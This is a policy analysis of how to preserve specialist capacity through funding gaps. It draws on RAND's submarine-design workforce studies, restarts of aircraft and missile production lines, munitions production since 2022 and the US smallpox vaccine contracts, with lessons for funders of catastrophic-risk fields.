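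RAND described the full team as a core surrounded by two rings. Core members spend most of their time on submarine design, whether or not the navy has ordered a new class. Designers in the middle ring work on other ships between submarine projects, and the outer ring is recruited from outside ship design. Ideally, the people in the middle ring would have worked on the previous submarine. RAND thought it safer to assume that its members would have only general shipbuilding skills, since many designers with submarine experience would have moved to other yards.

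The figure of 200 is the total number of people needed to sustain all the specialties. Some specialties need only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering need about two dozen each. RAND lists 18 specialties, so the average is about 11 people. Each specialty would have senior, mid-level and junior members.

The core includes designers at the main suppliers, such as Rolls-Royce, which provides the reactor plant. It excludes engineers who design combat systems, because other shipbuilding work maintains their skills. A funder could apply the same test to pandemic preparedness. Hospitals and drug companies will keep employing doctors and statisticians, so the funder need not pay for many of them. But those employers may not have anyone who knows how to plan for a kind of outbreak no health system has faced.

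The core of 200 people is about 27% of the peak team of 750, though this slightly overstates its share because the 200 include suppliers' staff and the 750 do not. RAND estimated that the core would cost perhaps £15 million a year, or £75,000 a person. Ten years would have cost about $270 million at the exchange rate of the time. If the next submarine risked an overrun like Astute's, the core would have paid for itself by preventing about a seventh of that overrun.

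Having 200 people on the payroll is not enough to keep every specialty going, however. In one of RAND's scenarios, the shipyard has work for about 230 designers during the last years of a project, but RAND doubts that they would be the right people to do so. A shipyard that needs many draughtsmen and few acoustics experts can lose its expertise in acoustics while its total headcount still looks adequate.

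The estimate is an informed judgement, and nobody has tested it by keeping 100 designers. Some of the people RAND consulted worked for shipyards that would gain from a high estimate.

### How the American simulation works

The US Navy's first gap in submarine design came later. It had been designing nuclear submarines almost continuously since the 1950s, but work on the Virginia design was ending and the navy planned no new class for several years. Two shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News, could design nuclear submarines. RAND assumed that one of them would start designing a new missile submarine in 2014, and that the design would take 15 years and 35 million hours of work, much like the Virginia's.

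RAND built a simulation that follows each yard's designers and engineers over time, grouped by skill, age and experience. At each step, some people retire or quit, others gain experience, and the yard hires or dismisses staff to match its workload. Three rules limit hiring. New recruits cannot exceed a fixed share of the existing staff, because experienced people have to train them. The workforce cannot grow beyond the project's planned peak, and the yard does not hire ahead of the work.

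The model then works out how much the staff can get done:

work done = sum over experience levels of (number of people × their productivity)

If the designers complete less work than is due, the unfinished work joins a backlog and delays the project. Each 1% of delay adds 1% to the design cost, a rule RAND took from the records of four submarine classes. The total cost also includes wages, overheads, recruitment, training and severance pay.

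An example in RAND's appendix, with invented numbers, shows why the size of the core matters. A ten-year design needs 100 people at its peak. Each year, recruits can add at most 25% to the workforce, and 3% of the staff quit. A newcomer is half as productive as an expert at first and catches up by the eighth year. If the yard keeps 50 people through the gap, the design costs 9% more than if it had kept all 100, but takes no longer. With 25 people it costs 15% more and takes 20% longer. With 10 people it costs 20% more and takes 70% longer.

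The schedule gets worse so abruptly because a team that grows by a fixed percentage takes a long time to recover from a very small start. If nobody leaves, a core of N people growing by 25% a year reaches 100 after

ln(100/N) / ln(1.25) years

That is about 3 years from a core of 50, 6 years from 25 and 10 years from 10, so each halving of the core adds roughly three years. Work on a new design builds up gradually anyway, so much of the delay has little effect until the core is very small.

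The delay in this example depends mostly on how fast the yard can hire. If the yard can expand by more than 50% a year, the size of the core makes little difference to the schedule. The productivity of newcomers affects the cost more, because a yard with many beginners has to pay more people to do the same work. A funder can therefore learn a lot about a field by asking how many newcomers each expert could train at once and how long those newcomers would take to become useful.

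### The cheapest core for a programme already planned

RAND ran the model with data from the two shipyards, comparing different sizes of core with a policy of keeping only the staff needed for existing work, which it called "doing nothing". The table's total costs cover both the gap and the new design, in 2006 dollars.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from doing nothing | about 3 years | about 7 years |
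| Cheapest number of people to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra staff during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost with that core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost of doing nothing | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from the core | 10% | 36% |

The 800 people at Electric Boat are the whole design workforce during the gap, and existing work would employ about 400 of them anyway. Keeping 800 removes the three-year delay. Keeping more than 800 adds more in wages than it saves, and a core of more than about 1,400 costs more than doing nothing. Newport News has more to gain from a core because its main design project, an aircraft carrier, was due to end in about 2015, which would leave it with fewer experienced people to rebuild from. The two yards also reported different rates of hiring, learning and departure.

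The right core size depends mostly on the size of the next project. If the design needs 30% more or less work than the Virginia did, the cheapest core is roughly 30% larger or smaller, which gives a range of 550 to 1,000 people at Electric Boat. Small changes in the workforce data also affect the estimate. Varying productivity and the hiring rate by five percentage points, and the departure rate by one, gives a range of 650 to 1,000 people at Electric Boat and 750 to 1,300 at Newport News.

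The start date has little effect on how many people to keep, but each year of delay adds about $100 million to the cost at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News. Keeping a core saves a larger percentage when the wait is longer, because a yard that had done nothing would have even fewer experienced people left to train recruits. At Electric Boat, the core saves 28–31% for a 2018 start, compared with 10–14% for a 2014 start.

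This seems to contradict the invented example in the previous section, in which a longer wait made a core less attractive. But RAND allows for the alternative getting worse as the wait goes on, whereas in the example, the benefit of the core was fixed. A funder should therefore ask how quickly a field decays after closure. A longer wait adds to the carrying cost either way, but it adds little to the benefit if most of the damage happens in the first two years, and more if the field would keep losing knowledge for a decade.

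RAND also assumes that the navy will order the submarine, but a funder hedging against long AI timelines cannot make that assumption. RAND's figures can still be used to estimate how likely an order would have to be for the core to be worth funding. At Electric Boat, design work after the gap costs about $2.9 billion with the core and $3.9 billion without the core. The navy would spend $600 million to save about $1 billion, which is worthwhile only if the chance of an order is above roughly 60%. At Newport News it would spend $900 million to save about $3 billion, so the threshold is about 30%. These thresholds leave out the value of getting the submarine three or seven years sooner, which could lower them a great deal. A navy less sure of ordering might also do better with a smaller core.

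Keeping designers at both yards would insure against losing one of them. If the yards split the work equally, the cheapest combined core is 950 people, and the total cost is 9% higher than at Electric Boat alone. But if sharing the job also creates a quarter more work, which RAND thought a reasonable guess, the total is 37% higher.

The model could understate or overstate the need for a core. It assumes that designers will stay in a shrinking industry, that graduates will still want to join it and that the essential skills will survive somewhere. If any of these assumptions fails, doing nothing is worse than the model suggests. But the model also does not count the engineers who support existing submarines as possible teachers for new recruits, which may exaggerate the need. The workforce data came from the shipyards, which had an obvious interest in the result. RAND checked the figures against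 those from other yards, which gives some protection against bias.

### Preserving skills and minimising cost

Much of the difference between Britain's 200 designers and Electric Boat's 800 comes from the size of the job rather than greater caution in the American study. RAND expected the British design to take about 11 million hours and the American one 35 million. The British core would have about 640 people if it were scaled up in proportion.

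The numbers also measure different things. The British study estimates a skill-preserving core, the number of people who have to keep working so that no essential specialty dies out. The American study estimates a least-cost core, the number of people the navy should keep to minimize the total cost of the gap and of a submarine it already plans to buy.

The size of the least-cost core depends much more on the navy's plans than the size of the skill-preserving core does. If the navy decides to buy a submarine that takes twice as much design work, the least-cost core roughly doubles, but preserving knowledge of acoustics takes about as many experts as before. If the navy cancels the submarine, there is no future cost to reduce, so keeping extra staff would save no money. A government that wanted to be able to design submarines one day would still need its skill-preserving core.

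The American study also describes a skill-preserving core at the US Navy's research centre in Carderock. Experts there judged that a full submarine design needed 349 of the centre's staff, and that 170 could maintain a minimum level of knowledge. The proportion varied widely between specialties. They wanted to keep 48 of the 73 people working on hull shapes, propulsors and fluid mechanics, but only 22 of the 60 working on acoustics and silencing.

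Carderock's core is about half of its full team, compared with roughly a quarter in Britain. One likely reason is that the centre does work that no company duplicates and has to run large test facilities such as water tunnels and model basins. RAND estimates that each person costs $323,000 per year, or $55 million for the core of 170. Other submarine work would cover about $23 million of this, leaving a net cost of $30–35 million a year to keep the core.

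A least-cost core can still fail to preserve skills if the yard keeps the wrong people. Electric Boat has identified 639 technical skills used in submarine design. About a tenth of technical skills take ten years of practice to learn, and some, such as certain kinds of silencing work, hardly exist outside submarine design. RAND divided up the 800-person core using the proportions from the Virginia project, and arrived at 25 acoustics engineers and 10 testing engineers.

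Those proportions are only a starting point, because a new submarine with electric drive would need more electrical engineers and fewer mechanical ones. Age also matters, because about 65% of Electric Boat's engineering support staff were over 50 and many of them could retire before the new project began. Union rules that protect senior staff may make it hard to keep the younger people who could replace them.

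A funder that expects to cut a field for three years and then restore it can use the least-cost approach, since it knows roughly what it will be rebuilding. Like Britain in 2005, a funder hedging against long AI timelines does not know whether it will want the full field again, or what work it would need from the field, so it has to start with the list of skills that would be hardest to replace.

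### Finding real work for the core

A core of submarine designers needs design work, because engineers lose skills they don't use and good ones may leave if they have no project for years. If that happens, the navy will have paid to keep a core through the gap and still lost it. Both RAND studies look for ways to keep the core busy, but most of the options would only partly solve the problem.

Updating the existing class is the easiest source of work. A shipyard may build the same class for 15 or 20 years, and the submarines' electronics become outdated in that time. The American Los Angeles class went through three versions in 20 years, and the updates occupied several hundred designers and engineers at the two yards. But most updates concern electronics, communications and electrical power. They seldom change the basic hull or the layout of the machinery, so the people who specialise in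 those get little practice.

Concept studies for future submarines exercise those skills. Germany pays for a new submarine design every six years, and many never go into production. A study team has only 25 to 50 members, though, so it can occupy only part of a core. Because its members know the design may never be built, they have less reason to be strict about risks. They also never hear from builders which parts were impossible to make.

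Designing other kinds of vessel is a poor substitute for designing nuclear submarines. Underwater drones need compact electronics, but they have no crew and almost certainly no reactor. Diesel submarines for export would use nearly all the right skills except the nuclear ones. However, RAND found too many established sellers competing for too few buyers, and thought that designers used to the safety standards of nuclear submarines would produce something too expensive to sell. Surface ships can occupy many of the designers, as they did in the United States, but the ship projects then under way were due to wind down before work on the next submarine began.

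Supporting submarines already in service seems more promising. In Britain about 1,000 designers and engineers at two other companies did this work, and RAND suggested that Barrow's designers share it. Both American yards were less optimistic, telling RAND that designers who spend more than a year on support begin to lose their proficiency at new designs. Support engineers solve problems in an existing submarine one system at a time, whereas designers of a new submarine have to fit all the systems together.

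Britain and the United States could also lend each other designers, as when Electric Boat sent staff to help finish the Astute drawings. This would fill the gaps only if the two countries designed submarines at different times, and in 2005 both were between designs. They would also have to share secret and commercially valuable information. RAND proposed starting with up to 50 people from each country, half working on updates and half on concepts for new missile submarines.

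None of these activities includes the hardest part of the job, which is making a whole submarine work as one machine. RAND concluded that updates, concept studies and drones together could not adequately sustain the British core. Like a team that only does concept studies, a pandemic core that only writes plans would rarely find out which of them were impossible to carry out. It would learn more from helping to manage ordinary outbreaks, even small ones.

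Outside income can keep some specialists going without a special programme. The American study surveyed suppliers that design parts for submarines and received 32 relevant replies. Three-quarters of these firms got less than half their revenue from submarines, and only one got most of its revenue from design work. Most could probably survive a gap in design work, although eight showed more than one sign of risk. A university department that teaches epidemiology is in a similar position, while an institute that works only on rare pandemics is closer to a submarine design office.

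RAND preferred to give designers an actual submarine to work on. For Britain, it looked at how the retirement date of the Vanguard submarines would affect the gap in design work. If they retired after 25 years, work on their successors should have begun in about 2003, and another gap of about six years would follow. If they lasted 40 years, there would be work for fewer than 200 designers for more than a decade. Retiring them after 30 to 35 years would largely close both gaps. For retirement after 30 years, design would start in about 2008.

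RAND recommended that the United States seriously consider starting the next design in 2009 instead of 2014 and spreading the same work over 20 years. The peak team would be about half as large, and the first submarine would still arrive in 2029. Electric Boat would keep about 900 people, but nearly all of them would have real work, so filling the gap would cost $50 million instead of $600 million. The total would fall to $2.9 billion, 17% less than the cheapest 15-year plan and 26% less than doing nothing. At Newport News the total would also be $2.9 billion, 22% less than its cheapest 15-year plan.

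These savings assume that a slower project takes no more work in total, which may be optimistic. Five more years of management cost money, the navy has more time to change its requirements, and some of the technology could be out of date by the time the submarine is ready. But at Electric Boat, the 20-year plan could cost about $600 million more than expected and still match the cheapest 15-year plan.

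A funder could similarly slow a useful project down instead of cancelling it and paying its staff to wait. A small team could spend ten years building a disease-surveillance system that a large team would have built in four. This works only if the project will still be worth having after the delay, and if the delay does not leave people exposed. It also commits the funder to a particular project, so the funder loses some of the flexibility that makes a core attractive.

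### What the two navies did next

In December 2006 the British government announced plans for a new generation of missile submarines, now called the Dreadnought class. RAND links the decision to the need to keep submarine designers in work, though the main purpose of such submarines is nuclear deterrence. RAND had also called designing a new class the ideal way to sustain the core of designers.

The US Navy's new class of missile submarine, the Columbia, will have 12 boats. Its missile compartment has the same design as the Dreadnought's, so the two countries did share part of the work. The navy originally expected the first boat in 2027, according to *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026). If the design took at least the 15 years that RAND assumed, it must have begun by about 2012. The wait until 2014 in RAND's main scenario therefore seems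 not to have happened, and the calculation that a core of 800 people would be cheapest has never had a real test.

The first Columbia is now due in 2028, a year later than planned but a year earlier than RAND had assumed. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the navy's submarine programmes, said that at the pace of February to April 2026 the remaining work would take about four years, too long to meet the 2028 date. Electric Boat doubled its weekly output by 20 July and has since raised it to nearly two and a half times the earlier pace. Gossrow reports that round-the-clock shifts, higher wages and better coordination with suppliers helped, but Gaucher warned that meeting the 2028 date would still take sustained effort.

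The US Navy has little room for another delay in replacing its Ohio-class missile submarines, which are wearing out. The head of its submarine force has said that it will not accept a gap in the sea-based deterrent during the changeover (Salem 2026, *Submarine Force Commander*). The shipyards' workload is also growing. In July the navy awarded $76.6 billion for five Columbia-class and nine Virginia-class submarines (Ceder 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*).

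The trouble in 2026 was with building the submarine, so it is weak evidence about whether the navy had kept enough designers. But it does show a limit of any core, since even a perfect design team cannot deliver a submarine on time if the shipyard is short of welders or a supplier is late with parts. A navy that wants to expand quickly has to maintain its shipyard workforce and suppliers separately.

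## Weapon production lines that were closed and restarted

Instead of paying its submarine designers every year, a shipyard could save money by dismissing them and storing the tools, drawings and instructions for whoever takes up the work later. In the early 1990s, the US military needed to know how well this approach works, because the Cold War had ended and many aircraft and missile production lines were about to close.

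*Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a RAND study for the Pentagon, collected records on 10 aircraft programmes and one missile programme. Manufacturers had closed and restarted seven of the lines and drawn up restart proposals for three more. For the eleventh, the Boeing 707, the study had only an account of the shutdown.

### What a restart saves

After the production contract, a restarted line delivered its first aircraft one to two years sooner than the original line had. Restarts still took about three years on average for major aircraft. Birkler thinks these figures understate the time saved, because an air force already has mechanics, manuals and spare parts for an aircraft in service, whereas an all-new design could take ten years.

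Setting up a closed production line again took about 10% of the original one-time labour. That figure comes from only two aircraft, the C-5 transport and the S-3 submarine hunter, and the S-3 restart was a proposal.

The labour needed to build each aircraft falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number built doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. The table gives averages for the restarted lines and their originals.

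| Type of labour | First restarted unit, as a share of the first original unit | Fall per doubling, original line | Fall per doubling, restarted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 20% | 12% |
| Quality control | 52% | 24% | 16% |
| Tooling | 40% | 31% | 26% |
| Engineering | 29% | 39% | 21% |

The engineering figure is the least reliable. It is about 20% in the study's summary, but the detailed results average 29% and come from only three observations, which range from 6% to 53%.

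Restarted lines improved more slowly partly because they had fewer mistakes left to correct. The original programmes had lost a lot of labour to late drawings, design errors and missing parts. Based on average production labour, the original line would catch up with the restarted one at about the 116th aircraft, but in practice it seldom did.

But most of the skill the workers had built up was lost. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the first aircraft built after the restart took at least as much labour as the tenth built originally, no matter how many the line had built before it closed.

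The loss also seems to happen early. Manufacturers at a 1992 RAND workshop agreed that a closed line suffers all its losses in the first year or two. The records partly support them. The length of the gap did not help predict the labour needed per aircraft, though it did matter once Birkler included the one-time work of restarting. No restarted line that had once reached full production began as badly as the original, although a 1957 Air Force model had assumed that all learning disappears after four years.

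A year or two is a modest saving. In the earlier invented example, a core that saved only one year was worth funding at odds of about 68% or better. But storing tools and drawings costs far less than keeping people, so it can be worthwhile at much lower odds.

### How to close a line so that it can reopen

Birkler calls the careful version of this approach "smart shutdown", which assumes that almost none of the current workers will be there for the restart. The manufacturers listed 40 items that a new workforce would find useful and judged 26 of them essential. Only three of the essential items cost much to keep: the tools for making and assembling parts, the master gauges for checking them, and any machine tools unique to the product.

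The other essential items are mostly documents, including drawings, test procedures, software source code, manufacturing plans, and lists of suppliers and possible replacements. The drawings have to match the last aircraft built, and thousands may be out of date at any time. If a restart is likely, the study suggests keeping a team of 10 to 15 people to update them. That team would be a small standing core, although it would maintain records rather than build anything.

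Films and interviews preserve knowledge that is missing from the documents. When one large aerospace company closed a line, it assigned 50 to 75 people to preservation and restart planning, which took about 18 months. Another 25 people followed the last unit through every step of production, noting where workers departed from the written plan and filming the critical operations. The team also asked all the production workers what they would want to pass on, and collected patterns and other aids from the shop floor.

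The manufacturers rated filmed job descriptions, lists of key people and "lessons learned" as optional. Birkler recommends filming and interviewing anyway, and keeping copies of documents in different places because companies reorganise and lose them.

Storing the tools from a closed production line can save much more money than it costs. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tools from the cancelled B-1A bomber, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion when the government ordered the B-1B. Ignoring interest, a saving of that size would justify the expense even if the chance of a restart were only just above 1%. But the estimate is Rockwell's own, and successful cases like this one are more likely to be reported, since companies have less reason to talk about tools they stored and never used.

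Contractors will rarely pay to preserve the tools themselves. Stored tools take up factory space, and a company cannot charge the cost to a contract that has ended. Some contractors also had reason to make sure an old line could never reopen, since it might compete with their next product. Birkler therefore recommends that the government pay for preservation as part of the last production contract. Preservation may cost less than disposing of the tools under government rules.

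A foundation that leaves a field has the same problem with its grantees, who have little reason to spend their own money on an archive for a funder that may never return. The foundation could pay for the archive in its final grant, and should do so before people start to leave. Some weapon suppliers finish their share of the work years before the last delivery, so a government that waits until that delivery will find them gone.

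### Warm lines, slow production and stockpiles

The study also roughly compares smart shutdown with three more expensive options. In a "warm line", the machines stay in place in the factory and at critical suppliers, and a few caretakers maintain them. This differs from a warm base because production stops and the production staff leave. The owner avoids reinstalling the equipment, but pays for the space and still has to train a new workforce.

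Running a production line slowly also keeps its workers. The Pentagon calls the slowest pace that makes sense the "minimum sustaining rate". *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian 2020) quotes the official definition, which includes keeping the line open and suppliers responsive.

Slow production can be expensive. Birkler cites an estimate that restoring the M-1 tank's production facilities after a long closure would cost roughly $1 billion. The slowest practical rate was thought to be about ten tanks a month, at $5 million each, so twenty months of slow production would cost as much as restoring the plants. Very rough calculations for other weapons give a break-even point of one to two years.

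This comparison treats the extra tanks as worthless. If the army valued each one at half its price, the break-even point would be 40 months.

Slow production can also be worth its cost when new workers take a long time to train. Birkler thinks that assembling and qualifying a new workforce to make specialised parts of a ship's nuclear reactor could take several years. Adding the five years or so needed to build the ship, the first delivery could take a decade or more.

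The last option is to build more than the military needs now, at an efficient rate, and store the surplus. One example in the study is storing B-2 bombers without their engines and electronics, so that the government pays in advance only for the part that takes longest to make. This keeps a supply of weapons but not the ability to make more, and the weapons can go out of date. *Industrial Athleticism*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that small radio-controlled drones in Ukraine quickly lost much of their effectiveness to jamming. It recommends storing enough simple weapons of this kind for the first months of a war and spending the rest of the money on the ability to design and build new ones.

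### Choosing which lines to preserve

Even cheap preservation is wasteful if nobody will ever want the product. Birkler proposes four questions for deciding which lines to prepare for a restart:

1. Can the decision wait, because the weapon is still in development or has funding for years to come?
2. Could the military plausibly need more of it than it plans to buy?
3. Could something else fill the need, such as a similar weapon, a stored one or a successor?
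4. Would a restart be practical, given its cost, the time it would take and how soon the weapon would be obsolete?

The study applied the first three questions to 115 weapon systems. It set aside 56 because the decision could wait, 7 because the military was unlikely to need more, and 17 because there was a better way to get more. That left 35 systems, or 30%. The fourth question would shorten the list further, but its answer depends too much on the circumstances of a future war to be known in advance. Birkler offers the list as an illustration and expects military experts to disagree with parts of it.

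The questions work well for a funder choosing among catastrophic-risk fields. If another funder will support a field for five more years, the decision can wait. The third question is probably the most useful, because it makes the funder look for substitutes.

One of the 35 systems was the Stinger, a shoulder-launched missile for shooting down low-flying aircraft. The study noted that a war could use up Stingers quickly and that no substitute was available or planned. The US Army had to restart production in 2022.

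### Why the aircraft were easier to restart than most things

The aircraft restarts happened under favourable conditions. The original manufacturers were still in business, and a large aircraft industry was still training workers. Birkler has no data on restarts without the original manufacturer, and warns that restarting could be much harder if a generation of skilled workers dispersed. The sample was also small, and few programme owners had done much at closure to prepare for a restart.

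Most of the lines had not closed completely. The C-5 and S-3 stayed in service, and their manufacturers went on making spare parts and doing maintenance, which kept some of the people and suppliers working, paid from another budget. The study recommends giving repair work to the original manufacturer to keep its skills active. This weakens the study as evidence for dismissing everyone, since a research field that loses its main funder may have no similar work to keep some of its people employed.

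Ammunition plants had a harder time restarting. Managers told RAND that after a long gap they often struggled to find anyone who knew how to run a particular line. One 16-inch shell had last been made in the 1950s, and nobody who had run its line was available. On other lines, idle machines broke down, suppliers had closed, or drawings omitted changes made under temporary waivers. New safety rules could also force a plant to move the whole line.

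### Missiles and shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the Pentagon a reason to expand many production lines at once. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine: Stinger; Javelin, a shoulder-launched anti-tank missile; GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket; and PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air defence system.

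| Missile | Before the invasion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US purchases for 18 years | No deliveries expected from the May 2022 order until at least mid-2026 |
| Javelin | Line only minimally active | Output up 14% from 2022 to 2024 |
| GMLRS | US and partners bought over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | Output up 40% by 2024 |
| PAC-3 MSE | US Army bought over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Output more than doubled from 2022 to 2024 |

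Loidolt concludes that purchases and investment before the war explain the differences among the four weapons. Emergency money does not explain them, because the Pentagon moved quickly for all four. For example, it placed a $624 million order for Stingers by the end of May 2022.

To make Stinger missiles again, Raytheon brought old test equipment out of its warehouses, an executive told Defense One (2023). Retired employees in their seventies came back to teach new ones how to build the missile, which is assembled by hand. But storage could not keep some of the missile's electronic parts from becoming obsolete, and Raytheon had to redesign them. Janes reported that one was a detector in the missile's seeker, which then had to go through a series of qualification tests.

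The manufacturers of 1992 were probably wrong to treat films and interviews as optional, because better records would have helped the new workers. But records would not have replaced a part that nobody makes any more. Raytheon had restarted the line seven times for foreign customers, but those customers supplied many of the rare parts themselves, which did nothing to keep the parts' suppliers in business. A field that keeps an archive but no working contacts could have the same trouble. Its plan for an outbreak might depend on a laboratory that has closed or an official who has left the job.

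Javelin is the best test of keeping a line running at a low rate, and its record is mixed. The line never stopped, so the army could keep receiving Javelins while it waited for Stingers. But the joint venture that makes the missile wanted to double output and fell far short of that by 2024. It lacked workers, test equipment and above all rocket motors, which have few buyers outside defence. According to Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence*, the venture planned to raise output from 2,400 to 3,960 missiles a year by late 2026, more than four years after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

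The manufacturers that expanded production quickly had done much more than keep their lines open. The makers of GMLRS had bought lifetime supplies of a critical chip and by 2021 were bringing in a second supplier of rocket motors. Work on a larger factory for PAC-3 MSE began in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before the invasion, the manufacturer already planned to make 500 missiles a year, so part of the apparent wartime surge came from a peacetime expansion that was on schedule.

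Loidolt's comparison therefore supports keeping a line open, but gives little reason to expect a minimal line to expand quickly. It covers only four missiles, and steady orders coincided with new factories and better management, so their effects are hard to separate. A funder could reasonably keep a small core and spend a little extra to remove likely limits on its growth, for example by funding a second laboratory or a training course that could take more students.

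Artillery shells are a useful check because they are far simpler than missiles. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the US Army made about 14,000 of its standard 155-millimetre shells a month (Stars and Stripes (2026)). By 2023 its existing facilities had doubled production to more than 28,000 a month, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. The Pentagon's inspector general found that monthly output had reached 36,000 by March 2026, far below the goal of 100,000 by October 2025 (Army Times (2026)). In February an army official had given a higher figure of 56,000 (Breaking Defense (2026)), which may refer to capacity rather than output.

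Much of the shortfall comes from one new factory in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 and was supposed to make metal parts for 30,000 shells a month. The army has spent two years and $469 million on it, but it has produced none, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts*. Stars and Stripes links the trouble to a decision to adapt older equipment for newer shells. One badly managed project is weak evidence about new factories in general, but this one failed to make even a simple product, and the army's early increase came from plants that were already working.

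Even active missile lines need years to expand substantially. The Pentagon plans to raise production capacity for PAC-3 MSE interceptors from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, and in July 2026 it awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for this expansion. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* puts the manufacturing time for advanced missiles at 25 to 51 months. It also notes that 92% of the PAC-3 MSE interceptors in the 2027 budget request depend on a spending bill that Congress may not pass.

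Rocket motors are still a bottleneck because two established companies dominate the industry. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* reports that new firms have entered it since the invasion, and that one of them, Anduril, expected to be able to make up to 6,000 tactical motors a year by the end of 2026. Several missiles use the same motors, so keeping a line open for each missile is not enough to expand production of them all at once. Managing the shared supply requires a plan that covers all the lines. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

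## The US smallpox vaccine factory

The US government has also tried to keep a vaccine production line ready for a biological disaster. In 2008 it agreed to place small, regular orders for the smallpox vaccine ACAM2000, partly to keep the factory's workers in practice. In 2012 it helped pay for three plants with spare capacity for pandemic vaccines, but then ordered very little from them. When Covid-19 arrived, hundreds of millions of doses went to waste at one of those plants, in Baltimore.

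### Why smallpox vaccine has no ordinary market

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, but governments still worry that someone might release the virus as a weapon. The smallpox vaccine ACAM2000 contains a live related virus, which a vaccinated person can pass on to others. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which now makes the vaccine, reports 5.7 suspected cases of heart inflammation per 1,000 people vaccinated for the first time, a risk few people would accept to avoid a disease that no longer exists.

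That leaves governments as almost the only buyers. The Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains that products for rare disasters have no general commercial market. It cites a 2016 study for the Defense Department, which found that the department would not buy enough of these products, at high enough prices, to match what a large drug company could earn by making something else.

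If a government buys a huge stock of vaccine once and lets the manufacturer stop production, replacing the expired doses years later could be as hard as restarting Stinger missile production.

### What the 2008 contract cost

Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Acambis awarded smallpox vaccine contract by US government* describes the ten-year, $425 million contract that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave Acambis, the vaccine's original maker. Acambis would move production to its sites in Canton, Massachusetts, and Rockville, Maryland. In years three to ten, the CDC would buy at least nine million doses a year at a fixed price. It could also buy up to 39 million doses in years five to ten, which would raise the contract's value to about $660 million.

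About two-thirds of the $425 million was for doses. The rest was for maintaining the vaccine's licence, for which the CDC would reimburse costs and pay a fixed fee. This work included a safety study in military personnel, a register of heart inflammation cases, and a trial to support changing the licence so that Acambis could make the vaccine in bulk at Canton.

The contract averaged $42.5 million a year. Licence maintenance alone cost about $14 million a year. The minimum order was 72 million doses over eight years, so each dose cost about $3.90, or $5.90 including licence maintenance.

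The carrying cost depends on whether the government needed the doses. If it needed every dose anyway, it paid about $14 million a year for the ability to make more. If it already had plenty of vaccine, the whole $42.5 million was the price of keeping the production line open.

The size of the stockpile suggests that the minimum orders served largely to keep the factory in practice. According to Emergent BioSolutions, the national stockpile had received almost 269 million doses of ACAM2000 by 2019. At nine million doses a year, replacing them all would take about 30 years. In an epidemic, the country would depend on stored doses, and the factory would mainly refill the stockpile afterwards.

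### How regular orders keep a factory ready

Officials at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal office that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, told GAO that workers at a vaccine plant have to practise and refine a process before they can make a product quickly and on a large scale. The plant also has to test its equipment and repeat the process many times to show that quality holds up at high volume. A company with no orders has little reason to hire experienced staff or do any of this.

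Regular orders also let the buyer check whether the plant works. BARDA officials said it was difficult to assess a site that was not making anything, and their audits and visits depended heavily on whether the site had an order. Licensing a plant also takes work. Before Acambis could sell vaccine made with its process at Canton, it needed trial data to get the new site approved.

The smallpox contract was therefore a real warm base, not just a warm line, because Acambis had to keep making vaccine.

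### Orders since 2019

In 2019 Emergent, which had since acquired the vaccine, won a successor contract to replace old doses and keep enough vaccine for every American. The contract was worth up to about $2 billion over ten years. The first year was worth about $170 million, and the government could choose whether to order in each of the other nine. The figures up to 2025 come from Emergent BioSolutions' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, and the latest from the company's June 2026 announcement.

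| Year | Order for ACAM2000 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about $170 million |
| 2020 | $176 million |
| 2021 | $182 million |
| 2022 | none |
| 2023 | about $120 million |
| 2024 | about $100 million |
| 2025 | $56 million |
| 2026 | $53 million |

These orders total about $857 million, less than half of the contract's $2 billion ceiling, with eight of the ten years gone. The government was free to order nothing, as it did in 2022. The 2026 order, which also covers diluent and other supplies, is still larger than the average year of the 2008 contract, though probably not after inflation.

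The government also has to stock a treatment for the vaccine's side effects. In 2019 it agreed to buy about $535 million of the treatment over ten years, also from Emergent. *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts* (Baker, 2026) reported that the government ordered about $54 million of it in March 2026. That was slightly more than the government spent on the vaccine three months later. Counting only the vaccine orders would therefore miss about half of what Emergent received for the smallpox core this year.

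### The mpox outbreak and a safer vaccine

Nobody has needed ACAM2000 for smallpox, but the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease, was something close to a test. Mpox spread through many countries that had never had an outbreak, and the United States recorded more than 26,000 cases between May and October. In *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*, a review for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Yang (2024) notes that nobody received ACAM2000 during the outbreak because there were concerns about its safety and doctors had another vaccine, Jynneos.

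Jynneos, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, uses a virus that cannot multiply in the body. That matters for mpox because HIV infection is associated with a higher risk of catching the disease and of dying from it, and people with severely weakened immune systems should not receive ACAM2000.

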